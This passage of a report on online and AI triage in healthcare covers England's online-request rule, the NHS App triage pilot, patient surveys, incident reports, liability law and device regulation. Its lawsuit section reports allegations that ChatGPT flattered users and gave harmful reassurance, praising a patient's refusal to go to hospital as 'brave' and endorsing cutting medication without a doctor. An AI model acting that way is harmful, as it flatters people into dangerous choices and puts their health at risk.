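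Requests were growing quickly before the rule took effect, so the rule cannot have caused all of the later increase. Several software suppliers also sent only partial data for April and May, and the suppliers with gaps differ from month to month, so May's apparent fall in requests may not be real.

The rise in online requests shown in the table may overstate the growth in demand, because an online request may replace a phone call. Appointments grew much more slowly than requests. Practices carried out 388 million appointments in the year to February 2026, an increase of 8.3 million, or about 2%. In February alone, they received almost 4 million more online requests than in the same month of 2025. Most of the new requests therefore did not lead to additional appointments. Some replaced calls, and some needed no appointment, since almost a third of the requests in May were not clinical. Others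 may have come from people who wanted an appointment and didn't get one. The published totals do not show how many requests fall into each group, so nobody can say how much demand the rule induced.

Practices received 5.5 million clinical requests in May, which gives an idea of how much reading is involved. If each request took the 4 minutes that Salisbury and colleagues assumed in their model of online-first care, an average practice would have spent about three hours on them every working day. The true figure could be much lower if receptionists handle many requests quickly, and answering the phone takes time too. GP leaders told Pulse that staff were spending more time going through requests and that practices could offer fewer face-to-face appointments as a result.

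The government and the BMA may both be right, because the rule could shorten the wait on the phone but lengthen the wait for someone to read a message.

The government imposed a newer contract in April 2026, and by September the BMA's GP committee was in dispute over it. Pye (2026), in *Extra £50 per patient would ‘regain’ ground lost to inflation*, reported that practices had begun collective action in May by ending some data-sharing agreements. The committee postponed plans to escalate when it returned to negotiations in September. It was asking for more money per patient and for clarity on how to turn "unsafe demand into manageable care".

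### The NHS App pilot

The government's next step is to add AI triage to the NHS App. The tool, called My NHS GP, asks patients about their problem, adapts its questions to their answers and can request photographs. Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients and four sites, tested it first. NHS England reported in July 2026 (*NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*) that the pilot had reduced the number of people queuing on the phone by 29% while patient satisfaction remained steady. The tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all users of the app by April 2028.

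Official descriptions leave it unclear whether a clinician reviews every request. NHS England says that the tool "either directs them to the most appropriate service" or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. Read literally, this means that the software alone directs some patients to a service. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits*, based on details from the NHS Transformation Directorate, describes a different process, in which the tool writes a summary, a clinician reviews it, and the practice then contacts the patient by phone or text message.

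Both accounts could be true if the Sussex practice reviewed every case and NHS England was describing what the tool will be able to do later. Ragu Rajan, a GP at the practice, said that the tool had not replaced clinicians' judgment, which fits HTN's account of the pilot but does not show what will happen elsewhere. A clinician who reviews every case may catch under-triage, but the practice saves time only if review is quick enough to meet the break-even calculated earlier. Leaving some cases unreviewed saves more time, but those patients then depend on the software's triage being correct.

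Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* reported that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool in the pilot, whether requests simply moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice's total workload fell. Without the number of users, it is impossible to say how much of the change at the practice was due to the tool. Pulse also cited a Health Foundation survey in which 49% of the public said they would be willing to use the feature.

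The 29% reduction may also reflect a much smaller fall in calls. In the one-server formula, if a receptionist is busy 95% of the time, 2% fewer calls would be enough to reduce the average number of people waiting by 29%. At 80% busy, it would take about 6% fewer. However, HTN's phrase "phone queue volumes" might instead refer to the number of calls, in which case the change would be much bigger.

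### A shorter phone queue and the wait for care

Suppose 100 people want help from a practice one morning and it has 60 appointments. All 100 phone at 8am, and the first 60 to get through are seen. The practice then introduces an app, and 29 people use it instead of phoning. The phone queue is shorter, but there are still only 60 appointments, so 40 people do not get one. If the app's convenience leads ten more people to ask for help, 50 do not get one.

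The app can still help by showing a practice all the requests, so that it can give the 60 appointments to the people who need them most instead of the fastest callers. The practice might also settle some requests by text message or send some patients to a pharmacist. The wait for care falls if enough requests end this way, or if the practice gains time for more appointments. To show whether waits have fallen, NHS England would have to publish the time from a patient's first request to the consultation or reply that dealt with it, including for people who phoned. To assess safety, it would need the same figure for urgent cases alone.

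### Smart Triage

An evaluation of another English system, Rapid Health's Smart Triage, did report waits for appointments. Smart Triage questions patients online and usually lets them book a suitable appointment straight away. According to GP at Hand's *What is Rapid Health Smart Triage and how does it work?*, a request goes to the clinical team only if no appointment is available or the case needs further review. Digital Health's *Midlands GP surgery reduces ‘8am rush’ through online triage* reported that at a practice in Sutton Coldfield with 54,000 patients, 82% of appointments were scheduled immediately after the assessment. Immediate booking avoids most of the reading time that other online systems require, but it also means that for most patients no professional checks the triage decision before the appointment.

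The consultancy Unity Insights evaluated AI triage at The Groves Medical Centre in New Malden from October 2023 to February 2024, with funding from a regional NHS innovation body. This made the evaluation more independent than a company's own case study. Griffiths (2024) reported in *AI-powered triage boosts patient access* that the wait for a pre-bookable appointment fell from 11 days to 3. The practice also delivered 8% more consultations a day without hiring anyone. MediWorld ME's *Revolutionary AI Smart Triage Transforms Patient Care* adds that phone calls at peak hours fell by 47%.

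These are better measures than the length of a phone queue, and an 8% increase in consultations could by itself clear a backlog at a nearly full practice. But the evaluation compared one practice with its own past over a few months. Practices usually reorganise their appointments and staff when they introduce new software, and the reorganisation may have caused much of the improvement.

The number of same-day appointments fell by 69%, which makes the headline figure harder to interpret. If the practice turned same-day slots into bookable ones, the wait for a bookable slot would fall, but some patients who would previously have been seen that day would wait up to 3 days. The effect on the average wait depends on the share of appointments that were originally same-day. If 60% had been same-day, with no wait, and the rest had taken 11 days, the average wait would have fallen from 4.4 days to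 about 2.5. If more than about 79% had been same-day, it would have risen.

The average matters less than which patients lost their same-day appointments. Under the old system, patients got a same-day slot by phoning early, so many of them probably could have waited safely. The Smart Triage software now determines who waits, and the 69% fall is a success only if the software rarely gives a later appointment to someone who needs to be seen that day.

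## Surveys and incident reports

General chatbots have no clinic records to examine, so most evidence on their everyday use comes from company usage figures and polls. Evidence of serious harm comes mainly from safety investigations, coroners and lawsuits, because such harm is too rare to show up in an evaluation of a few practices.

### How many people ask

According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day, and one in four of its 800 million regular users does so each week. These figures imply that people who ask in a given week do so on about 1.4 days on average.

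US polls differ widely on the share of adults who have used AI for health. In an OpenAI survey, three in five adults said they had done so in the past three months, but the respondents were ChatGPT users, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Gallup sampled the whole adult population and found that one in four had ever done so, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026).

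| Period | Group | Asked AI about health |
|---|---|---|
| Each day, January 2026 | ChatGPT users worldwide | over 40 million |
| Each week, January 2026 | ChatGPT users worldwide | about 200 million, or over 230 million with wellness questions |
| Each week, July 2026 | ChatGPT users worldwide | over 300 million |
| Past three months | US adults in OpenAI's survey | 60% |
| Ever | US adults in Gallup's survey | 25% |

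The 230 million figure comes from OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT Health. None of these figures measures how many people asked how urgently to seek care. For example, nearly 2 million messages a week in the United States are about health insurance. Dodds reports in *Over 40 million are using ChatGPT for health advice, report finds* that 55% of those in OpenAI's survey who had used AI for health had checked or explored symptoms.

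### Fourteen million skipped visits

Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults between 27 October and 22 December 2025 for West Health, a nonprofit funded by two philanthropists. Gallup recruits its panel at random by phone and post, and mails a paper questionnaire to people without regular internet access. The margin of error is 2.1 percentage points for the full sample and larger for subgroups.

Most of the detailed results cover people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days. Of these, 59% had used it because they liked to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% because they liked to do so afterwards. Only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. Most (84%) still saw a health professional, but 14% said AI's advice had led them to skip a visit they would otherwise have made.

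Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, convert that 14% into an estimated 14 million adults. This estimate does not match the other published figures. West Health says that one in four adults, or 66 million people, have ever used AI for health, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. People who had used it in the past 30 days cannot outnumber those 66 million, so the true figure should be about 9 million or lower. Neither West Health nor Gallup explains the difference.

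The published results also give no matching figure for visits that AI prompted, so they can't show whether AI raised or lowered the total number of visits. EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll by eHealth, an online health insurance seller, that asked about both. Among US consumers who used AI for health guidance, 37% said the advice had led them not to get care, 30% said it had led them to get it, 27% said it had changed nothing, and 6% said they had changed something about care they were already receiving.

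This poll is weaker evidence than Gallup's. EMARKETER, a market research firm, gives no sample size, question wording or time period, and an insurance seller has a commercial interest in the subject. Gallup asked only about the past 30 days, which may explain why its figure of 14% is so much lower than this poll's 37%.

Even if both of eHealth's percentages are right, the seven-point gap between them does not mean that visits fell. Someone who skips care may avoid one appointment, while someone who seeks it may need a GP, a blood test and a specialist. EMARKETER also cites a report by the software company Tebra, in which seeking a second opinion from AI after an appointment led to another visit about half the time.

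### Why a skipped visit is hard to interpret

Some people who skip a visit free an appointment, while others go without care they needed, as with the NHS 111 Online users who contacted nobody. Gallup would record the same answer from someone who skipped a visit for a cold and someone who skipped one for a heart attack, and would miss anyone who died.

EMARKETER suggests that the 37% may reflect false reassurance, but it may equally reflect good advice to people with colds. Asking users whether the advice was safe doesn't show which explanation is right, because people can report only the bad advice they recognise. In Gallup's survey, 11% said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe.

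At most about 1,400 of Gallup's respondents had recently used AI for health, so roughly 200 reported skipping a visit. If one skipped visit in 1,000 led to serious harm, the survey would probably include no such case, although 9 million skipped visits would lead to 9,000 cases of serious harm. A larger poll would not solve the problem, because only medical records and a comparison group could show the effect.

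### People who cannot get care, and people who cannot get online

Some people use a chatbot because they have no easy way to see a doctor. Among the recent users Gallup surveyed, 27% said they didn't want to pay for a visit, 14% said they couldn't pay and 16% said they couldn't reach a provider. In households earning under $24,000 a year, 32% had used AI because they couldn't pay, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

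If patients could not have visited a doctor anyway, a chatbot does not divert them from a visit. The fair comparison for these patients is with no professional advice, so a chatbot could help them even if it performs worse than a doctor. It could also advise them to seek care that they cannot afford.

OpenAI's evidence on distance is thin. OpenAI counted about 580,000 health messages a week from places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, a tiny part of the billions it reports worldwide. It also says seven in ten US health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This is less striking than it looks, because if clinics also close at weekends, 73% of the hours in a week fall outside that period. People ask little while asleep, though, so they probably do favour evenings and weekends to some extent. Gallup's finding that 42% of recent users had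 wanted help outside normal hours is better evidence.

Some patients lose access when a clinic moves online. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) spoke to patients and visited practices for its 2024 report, *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*. Some patients had no suitable device, couldn't afford internet credit or had trouble reading the questions. Practices told some of them to have a relative fill in the form, which meant disclosing private problems to that relative.

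Several patients said their practice insisted on the online form. Some went to an emergency department instead, and others went without care. Patients in different parts of the country also wrongly believed that a practice would no longer see them if they couldn't use the form. An online system can therefore reduce requests to a practice partly by losing patients who need care, some of whom add to the queue at the hospital.

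### Urgent messages that staff answered late

The dispute over England's October 2025 rule was partly about whether urgent requests would go unread. At least one patient has died after a similar delay. *Allan Hamilton* (Mutch, 2024), a coroner's report on preventing future deaths, describes a man who emailed his GP practice on 14 November 2023 to say he was having difficulty breathing and wanted advice. The practice replied on 17 November, asking whether he still needed an appointment. Two days later he was found unresponsive at home, having died of pneumonia.

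Mutch concluded that the patient would probably not have died that day if he had seen a doctor on 14 November. The cause was delayed human review, and no triage software was involved. The practice encouraged patients to contact it electronically but had no system for tracking emails and no clear way to triage them. Software that asked about breathing might have told him to seek help at once.

HSSIB found a case among reports of serious incidents in which staff read a patient's message but misjudged it. The patient, who feared skin cancer, visited a practice and was told to complete an online request. The patient mentioned a history of skin cancer, and a GP phoned and made a non-urgent referral, which was appropriate for the type of cancer suspected. While waiting, the patient wrote again to say the problem was getting worse, and described signs of a more aggressive cancer but did not repeat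 the history. Administrative staff assumed that specialists were already following the patient and marked the second request as routine.

Two weeks later, a GP suspected the more aggressive cancer and referred the patient urgently. The patient needed complex surgery. People made the triage decision here too, but the local investigator also blamed the tool's questions and how it worked with other systems to show a patient's history. If the first request had appeared beside the second, staff might have noticed the danger.

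HSSIB found few reports like this one. Staff at the practices it visited gave other examples of actual or potential harm and acknowledged that they did not always report such incidents. HSSIB also saw several cases in which someone had copied a request into the wrong patient's notes. Before the 2025 rule, some practices limited daily online requests partly for patient safety.

Coroners' reports are no more complete. Patient Safety Learning's *Concern raised over death of five patients seen remotely by GPs* describes five reports in which the coroner, Mutch, raised concerns about remote appointments, but these appointments were mainly by telephone. Reports for England and Wales have been online since 2013, but Voicing Loss' *Mending a broken ‘system’ to learn lessons following inquests* says that nobody oversees them or can readily analyse trends in them. The small number of known cases therefore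 does not show that online consultation is safe.

### A pastor who stayed in his recliner

Lawsuits against OpenAI quote the chatbot directly, which the official reports do not. But the patients' lawyers chose the quotations from much longer conversations, and no court has yet tested the allegations described here.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, brought the lawsuit closest to triage. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, his blood pressure readings after a dizzy spell in June 2025. Four days later he had a worse spell while preaching. Emergency staff examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT told him to take it easy, diagnosed a nervous system disorder and encouraged him to rest in a recliner.

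On 10 June he was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far he was from his chair, and it gave him instructions for scooting back across the floor. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, its reply described his choice as "incredibly brave". On 13 July, hours after ChatGPT had described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous", he called an ambulance, and doctors found large blood clots in both lungs.

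They attributed the clots to his lack of movement and said that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT repeatedly under-triaged him and encouraged the behaviour that made him ill. Other influences also played a part, as emergency staff had not sent him to hospital in June, doctors had dismissed his symptoms for years, and he rejected the advice of people around him. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* quotes OpenAI as responding that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that blaming chatbots alone oversimplifies people's medical decisions.

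The tests on written cases would probably have missed this kind of failure. TriageBench limited conversations to ten turns, but Winters had used ChatGPT for more than a year, and it stored memories of earlier conversations. In October 2024 its replies to him included advice to consult a professional about a numb thigh. His lawyers say such reminders became rarer as he used it more. Researchers could test that claim by describing the same emergency to a model at the start of a conversation and again after weeks of messages.

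### Lawsuits over medicines

Three other suits concern medicines more than triage, but the patients were also deciding whether to rely on a professional.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with epilepsy, sent ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, while seeking a lower dose of an antidepressant, she asked ChatGPT whether they could cut the pills without telling the doctor, and it replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that". *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports her parents' allegation that it also helped her stop her epilepsy drug, lamotrigine, which she reduced from 400 milligrams a day to zero. She died of a seizure in February 2026. She had already been having seizures almost daily while on medication,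 so a court would have to decide how much the change contributed.

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, felt sick after taking kratom, a supplement sold as an energy booster. His parents allege that on 31 May 2025 ChatGPT advised him to take Xanax, a sedative, for the nausea, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*. He died of an overdose. The complaint also says that GPT-4o had helped him choose drugs before, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, so his own drug use and the software's alleged advice are hard to separate. OpenAI said he had used an earlier version that is no longer available, Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reported.

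David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington, says ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He was later hospitalised with mental health problems, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

The chatbot in the Sichuan trial was cautious about medicines. GPT-4o, which Winters and Nelson both used, was far less cautious when the Sichuan researchers tested it. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Newer models may give such advice less often, but it is impossible to tell from the lawsuits how often any model gives it.

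### The missing counts

To calculate a rate of harm from incidents, researchers would need to know how many people asked for comparable advice. OpenAI's 300 million weekly users are the wrong denominator because many of them asked about diets or insurance bills. If 1% asked whether to seek urgent care, and one in 1,000 of those suffered serious harm after bad advice, 3,000 people would be harmed each week. A handful of lawsuits is not evidence for or against such a number, because most injured people never sue and many would not connect the injury to a chatbot.

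Prevented harms are even harder to count. OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision, which the family attributed to fatigue. The daughter entered the symptoms into ChatGPT and received a warning about dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother's blood pressure reading was high, and she went to hospital and recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. OpenAI chose this story to promote its product, just as lawyers choose the worst conversations for a complaint, and nobody knows how many cases of either kind there are.

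Emergency departments could start counting these cases by asking every new patient whether they had consulted a chatbot, what it had advised and whether they had come sooner or later as a result. This would record some patients who were delayed by the advice and some who were helped by coming sooner, but it would miss everyone who stayed at home.

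## Who is responsible when the advice is wrong

Suppose an online service advises the 54-year-old woman with the tight chest to see a GP within two days, and she has a heart attack that night. Suppose also that emergency treatment that morning would have prevented lasting heart damage. Whether anyone owes her compensation depends on whether a clinic chose the software, whether a clinician checked its advice, and whether she can prove that better advice would have changed the outcome.

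### One missed heart attack and three services

English law is a useful example because lawyers recently published a legal statement on how it applies to AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group. It came out on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), and does not bind the courts. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, says no relevant case has yet clarified the standard of care for AI tools.

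If a GP approved the app's advice, a court would apply the ordinary test of clinical negligence, which is whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported the GP's decision and whether those doctors' view has a logical basis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that professionals risk liability if they don't understand the tool or properly oversee its output. A GP who approved the advice in five seconds and missed the words "tight since breakfast" would have a weak defence. But if the app's summary had left those words out, relying on it might have been reasonable, and the claim against the GP could fail.

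A clinic can be liable even if no clinician checked the advice. An NHS trust, which runs hospitals and other services, has a non-delegable duty of care, so it remains responsible when it hands a task to someone or something else. Clyde & Co conclude that a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. A court might well reason similarly about a GP practice. The trust could try to recover the compensation from the supplier, which is much easier if the contract requires the supplier to pay. NHS Resolution expects far more claims against NHS organisations than against developers.

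If the woman used a general chatbot, no clinic has a duty to her, so she would have to sue the company behind it. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. But harm from a chatbot's answers about chest pain may count as foreseeable, since OpenAI itself publishes figures on how many people ask about health.

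She might prefer to claim under strict product liability, which would require her to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. In Britain, however, this typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. A scanner with built-in AI could qualify, but a chatbot on a phone probably would not. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing the definition of a product. The EU has revised its directive to count software as a product, and member states are due to apply the change to products sold from 9 December 2026.

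American courts have also been reluctant to treat standalone advisory software as a product, according to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. Richard Anderson, who heads a malpractice insurer, says in Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026) that there is almost no precedent for holding AI accountable. The lawsuits against OpenAI described earlier could help create one.

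In each of the three English cases, the woman would also have to show that proper advice would probably have prevented the damage. A company could argue that she would have ignored advice to go to hospital. Among the older Healthdirect callers mentioned earlier, 68.6% followed that advice, so the general evidence would favour her. The company could also argue that she was partly to blame for answering "no" when the app asked about pain. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes that this kind of argument is less likely to succeed against a private user than against a business.

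### Medical device or general information

Negligence law applies after someone has been harmed. Medical device law sets out what a manufacturer must show before selling a product, and it applies only to products with a medical purpose.

In Britain, that purpose depends on what the manufacturer claims in its labels, instructions and advertising. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) gives an example in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), its guidance on software that records consultations. A program that only summarises what a doctor and patient said is not a medical device, but the same program becomes one if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Similarly, the MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) describes general-purpose LLMs sold without medical claims as unlikely to be devices,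 and LLMs adapted for medical purposes as likely to be.

Triage fits awkwardly into this scheme. Under *Symptom checkers*, an undated appendix to the MHRA's software guidance, a tool that lists the conditions most likely to explain a user's symptoms may be a device, but one that only tells people to see a GP or go to an emergency department is unlikely to be. Yet the advice to wait is what harmed the woman, and it would have been just as dangerous with or without a list of possible causes. The boundary is also unclear, because the appendix lists "triage" among its "indicative words and phrases".

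A test based on the manufacturer's intended purpose is harder to apply to LLMs. A chatbot sold as a writing assistant can give advice about chest pain, which a fixed questionnaire about sprained ankles cannot do. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from a programme for testing AI devices, acknowledges that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine what an LLM produces.

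US law has a similar concept, "intended use", but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can look beyond a company's claims to the product's design and how customers actually use it. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), published by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues on this basis that ChatGPT Health is a medical device. OpenAI says the product is not intended for diagnosis, but the company can predict that people will ask about a lingering cough and has not designed the product to refuse. The argument is plausible, though the FDA has not adopted it.

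### The rules in the United States

On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals make decisions. The agency did not ask for public comment on the revision, and the text never specifically mentions AI (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The guidance covers only tools for professionals (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026), so it does not settle how the FDA will treat apps that advise patients directly. In older guidance on mobile apps, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce device rules against questionnaires that recommend a type of health facility.

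The FDA next published a discussion paper, on 18 August 2026, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper shows how officials are thinking about triage, but it is not guidance and changes no rules. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, describes the FDA's grid, which rates software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department for chest pain ranks as high-risk, even though the software only provides information. Patient-facing tools may rank higher than similar tools for doctors because patients are less able to spot mistakes.

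The paper also counts unnecessary escalation as a failure, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to hospital. Testing would cover changes over a long conversation and whether the chatbot resists giving too much reassurance, both relevant to the allegations in the Winters lawsuit. A company would have to test the product that users see, not just the underlying model.

### The rules in the European Union

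The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. An outside body must certify devices in these classes. Great Britain still classifies devices under an older EU directive, and the MHRA's appendix puts most symptom checkers in class I, where manufacturers generally declare their own compliance. The same app could therefore need outside certification in the EU but not in Great Britain.

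The AI Act separately lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk in Annex III. The requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices.

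A triage tool can be both a listed system and a medical device, so there is some doubt about when the Act's high-risk requirements will apply to it. It is also debatable whether a website that mostly handles colds and rashes counts as emergency triage. In either case, companies do not have to meet these requirements yet.

### The British proposals

The MHRA set up an independent commission in September 2025 to recommend new rules, and it reported a year later. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the main proposals. New AI models would first operate under close supervision and would receive fuller authorisation once they had performed safely. Regulators would monitor them throughout their use, and the public could look up reported incidents.

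HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the commission's finding that many manufacturers place their own AI products in class I, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks. The commission also found that some products may need more oversight before use. It wants a clearer definition of a medical device, fines for companies that break the rules, and a way for patients to get redress when their care is below a reasonable standard.

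These are only recommendations, and the government will respond to them separately, according to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026). The NHS App's triage tool is due to reach all users by April 2028, so the government may have to decide how to supervise such tools during the rollout.

### What disclaimers achieve

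In its terms of use from late 2024, OpenAI told users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. For US users, it also capped its liability at 100 dollars or a year's fees, whichever was greater.

Such disclaimers have limited legal effect. The MHRA's 2026 guidance rejects general disclaimers such as "this product is not for diagnosis" when a company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, and it calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction. Similarly, according to the FDA's discussion paper, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a firm recommendation any less firm. In Britain, consumer law prevents a business from using its terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. In *Defensive AI*, Gringras expects defences based on disclaimers in the United States to face "significant obstacles". A disclaimer could still help a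 company argue that a user should not have relied on an answer.

In a 2025 audit, researchers led by Sonali Sharma found that the share of LLM answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. *Directional AI Advice* cites this audit and another from 2026 as evidence that disclaimers and advice to see a professional are more common for urgent questions, vary between developers and change form over time. A count of standard disclaimers may therefore miss answers that tell someone to see a doctor, even though "call an ambulance now" would be far more useful to the woman with the tight chest than "I am not a doctor".

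California's Assembly Bill 489, signed in October 2025, bans developers and operators of AI from using words or design features that imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care. Professional licensing boards can investigate and penalise violations. The law could apply to a chatbot that presents itself as a doctor, however good its advice, but an honestly labelled chatbot would not violate it just by giving wrong advice.

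### How liability changes the advice

Liability can affect which setting a developer chooses, as the example of 10,000 users shows. Moving from the balanced setting to the cautious one prevents 14 missed emergencies but adds 1,470 unnecessary hospital visits. Suppose a missed emergency causes $30,000 of harm on average, because most of these patients still get care in time, and an unnecessary visit costs $500. The cautious setting then prevents $420,000 of harm but adds $735,000 in visit costs, before counting the longer waits for everyone else.

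Under strict liability for missed emergencies, the developer would save the 420,000 dollars and pay none of the 735,000, so it would choose the cautious setting even though the balanced one was better overall. It would also choose the cautious setting if a missed emergency caused 100,000 dollars of harm, in which case that setting would be better overall.

If liability is weak, patients bear the losses. An operator rewarded for reducing visits could choose the strict setting, which misses 60 emergencies and causes patients $1.8 million of harm. The developer's caution in the Sichuan trial fits the first pattern, although fear of lawsuits was only one possible explanation for it.

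In principle, a negligence rule should avoid both extremes, because a developer that took reasonable care would not have to pay for every missed emergency. But courts hear from patients like the woman with the damaged heart and not from the 1,470 people who went to hospital unnecessarily. A health service can correct for this by writing penalties for both missed emergencies and unnecessary hospital visits into its contract with a supplier, but nobody has such a contract with a general chatbot.

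*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies AI that acts as a doctor instead of assisting one. In Chan's analysis, the best liability rule depends on what a court can determine from the medical record. Suppose a patient's record shows what she typed, what the app asked and advised, and what she did next. If a court can use it to separate the app's mistake from her delay and from the natural course of the disease, making the developer pay for the app's errors gives the developer the right incentive to prevent them.

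If the record is too vague to separate these causes, the same payment also compensates patients for losses they could have avoided by following the advice. Economists worry that this makes people less careful. That seems a small risk with heart attacks, which people want to avoid anyway, but it may matter more for someone who skips a routine follow-up. Chan finds that the best rule depends on the record and could range from no liability to strict liability.

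Chan also warns of "algorithmic defensive design", in which a developer shapes the record as well as the advice. An app might ask users to tick a box confirming that they have no chest pain, and the developer could then cite the tick in court. The woman who thinks of her symptom as discomfort rather than pain would tick it. NHS Resolution advises health organisations to keep their own records of which version of a tool was in use and how staff considered its output, so that they would depend less on the developer's account.

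Fear of liability can also make advice too vague. Gringras argues that most leading models give hedged answers to members of the public who describe symptoms, but give the full clinical picture to doctors who describe the same ones. If a model identifies a life-threatening condition but its answer to the patient omits it, the developer could face a claim for the omission. Courts have not yet tested this idea, but such liability would give developers a reason to make advice clear as well as cautious.

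### For and against clinician review

Mandatory clinician review gives the patient someone accountable and adds another chance to catch mistakes. The British commission took evidence from more than 12,000 people and found that meaningful human oversight was one of the main conditions for their support. An FDA advisory panel was similarly reluctant to recommend a hypothetical therapy chatbot for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight, according to RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots*.

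The objection about staff time depends partly on how many hours the reviews would take. With the balanced setting, the software tells 8,350 of the 10,000 users that they do not need emergency care, but 20 of them do need it. If staff spent 30 seconds reviewing each of the 8,350 cases, they would need about 70 hours. If they caught half of the missed emergencies, that would be about seven hours for each one caught. That could be a good use of their time, but at a nearly full clinic it would lengthen the wait for everyone else.

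Reviewers may catch fewer than half of the mistakes, because only about one reassuring answer in 418 is wrong. A reviewer could go for days without finding a mistake and start approving everything. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, the FDA recognises this tendency to over-rely on software, known as automation bias, and links it especially to urgent decisions. Xiao's model, described earlier, shows that a busy company may also have a financial reason to encourage quick approval.

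Clinicians remain legally responsible even when their review of the AI's advice has become a formality. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warned in 2026 that clinicians could bear all the liability for defective AI, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. The society has an interest in limiting claims against its members, but the gap in product liability law supports its concern. Clyde & Co recommend that clinicians who use chatbots record why they used the tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with its answer. If a practice handled 45 online requests a day and a similar note for each took 30 seconds, the notes would add more than 20 minutes of work a day.

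To save clinicians' time, a clinic could have them review only the cases where a mistake would be most dangerous, such as those where a patient mentioned chest symptoms but was not given emergency advice. It could also add test cases with known errors to see whether reviewers notice them. Without such a test, a clinic can show that a clinician approved each case, but not that the approval made patients safer.

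### When the alternative is no care

Requiring review and outside certification costs money and may make a service slower or unavailable. *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, favours light regulation partly on these grounds. It cites Doctronic, the commercial service tested in TriageBench, which renews prescriptions for 4 dollars. *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a chatbot lets people ask about their health at any time, without waiting or embarrassment.

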